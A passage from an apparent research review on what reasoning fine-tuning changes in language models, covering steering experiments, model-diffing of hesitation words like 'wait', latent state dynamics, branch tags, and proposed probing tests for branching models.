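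A better prompt might also close some of the gap. The 2026 version gives the base model a bare question-and-answer prompt so that the prompt itself doesn't encourage reasoning. This makes the cause of any reasoning clearer, but it may also lower the starting score. In the 2025 version, the reasoning model chose the kind of step and also helped choose the tokens, because the hybrid tried several steering strengths and kept the token to which the reasoning model gave the highest probability.

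The 11% is also hard to interpret. SFT may have taught those models procedures their base models lacked, or the steering may have failed to capture what they learned. The second explanation is plausible because the 2026 version trained its directions on responses of at most 2,048 tokens, and models of this kind often write much more. In the 14-billion-parameter SFT pair, 82% of the steered tokens on MATH500 were steered towards restating the problem, which is unlikely to add much. In the 32-billion-parameter RL pair, calculation was the most common category, and 9% of the steered tokens were steered towards working through cases one by one, the category closest to branching.

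The two papers' results are broadly consistent for the Llama pair that Ward and colleagues studied. In the 2025 version, steering raised the base model's MATH500 score only from 27.8% to 29.6%, while the reasoning model scored 79.8%.

These results show that fine-tuning can teach a model when to use an ability it already has, as well as a new layout or a new ability. In Sheikh's experiment, for example, training mainly taught the base model to open a reasoning block, which it could already use. Similarly, a branching model has learned a strategy if it now compares approaches on the problems where that helps, even if it has learned no new way to solve problems. If it only puts tags around exploration it would have done anyway, it has learned a format.

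A model can also learn the wrong cues for when to use a reasoning strategy. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on another model's reasoning chose between straightforward and backtracking solutions based more on irrelevant wording than on the problem's structure. Starting the response with "To" instead of "Okay" could considerably change its length and accuracy.

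### Comparing models before and after training

Two 2026 studies looked at what reasoning training changes inside a model. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They trained a small add-on to reproduce the changes fine-tuning made to the model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. The add-on has about 229,000 features, each active on only a few tokens.

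Only 2.5% of the features accounted for most of the model's hesitation. Some promoted words such as "wait", while others were active only on fixed parts of the prompt template, including the tag that opens the reasoning. Removing both kinds from the add-on cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of responses. Accuracy didn't change on three of four benchmarks but fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025, the hardest one.

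The team also traced one "wait" that followed a correct answer of 70. The answer contributed little to producing the "wait", and the team found no new feature that checked the answer. They conclude that training had made the model produce "wait" by reflex, although the base model's computation might include some checking. This is the clearest internal evidence of a model learning an outward sign of reasoning largely separately from its accuracy. However, the method leaves out changes to attention, and a branching model would have to combine its branches through attention.

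Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, found a broader change. They recorded an activation at the end of each sentence and compressed it to a shorter vector $z_t$. They then fitted a model in which reasoning switches between a few hidden states, each with its own rule for the next sentence:

$$z_{t+1} = A_{s_t} z_t + b_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t,$$

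where $s_t$ is the current state and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. In all four pairs of models, switching between states was further from random after reasoning training. Despite the title, persistence rose clearly only in the Llama pair, where the chance of staying in the same state went from 0.70 to 0.82. In the three Qwen pairs, it changed by between −0.01 and +0.05.

The difference remained when the team used only problems that both models solved. But the activations came from each model's own responses, so the pattern may partly reflect differences in writing style. Giving both models the same text, as Ward and colleagues did, would help show how much of it does. Harrasse and colleagues also report that transferring the fitted dynamics to base models improved their performance on hard problems, which a difference in writing style can't easily explain.

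### Whether tags change later computation

When branches are isolated from each other, as in Multiverse and the NPR model of Wu and colleagues, the tags affect later computation by design. Multiverse also starts every branch at the same position number. Activations after a tag would therefore differ from those in ordinary text even if training had taught the model nothing about branching. A fair test would change only the tags and keep the isolation and position numbers fixed.

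Some evidence suggests that boundaries matter in ordinary reasoning models. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), replacing the names of the tags between thinking and answering with arbitrary words made little difference, but removing the separators lowered performance sharply. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) describes an RL method that gives extra credit to tokens that pass a lot of information to later ones. The method scored 38.8% when it credited only structural separators, 37.6% when it credited only content words, and 39.4% when it credited both. Models may gather information at boundaries and use it later. If so, a branch tag could be useful as a separator even when the branches contain nothing new.

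### What a convincing result would need

Internal evidence would be convincing if a feature predicted branching on new tasks and altering it changed both the branching and the answer. To find such a feature, an experimenter could sample many responses to each problem and train a probe to predict branching from activations well before the opening tag. Comparing branching and sequential responses to the same problem would stop the probe from relying on the problem's wording. The probe should then work on unfamiliar tasks without retraining, such as coding tasks for a model trained on mathematics.

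Next, the experimenter would strengthen and weaken the feature and compare the effects with those of equally large changes in random directions. Sahoo and colleagues ran this control, but on at most 15 questions, which is enough to detect only a large effect. Failing to change the model's behavior by steering a single layer also wouldn't show that the feature has no influence. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering one layer faded within a few layers, but the effect of steering a range of layers lasted to the output.

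A feature that only switches the tags on and off could still pass this test, because removing useful branches also changes the answer. A stricter test would block the tags and then weaken the feature. If the model then tried fewer alternatives in ordinary prose, and its accuracy fell on problems where branching had helped, the feature would control exploration and not just layout. Repeating the test on the starting model would show whether the feature existed before fine-tuning and whether it already had the same effect.

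None of these studies probed or steered a model trained to branch. Multiverse-32B would be a good model to start with because it branches in only about two thirds of its responses, leaving sequential responses to compare with the branching ones. NPR would be a poor choice because it always branches.
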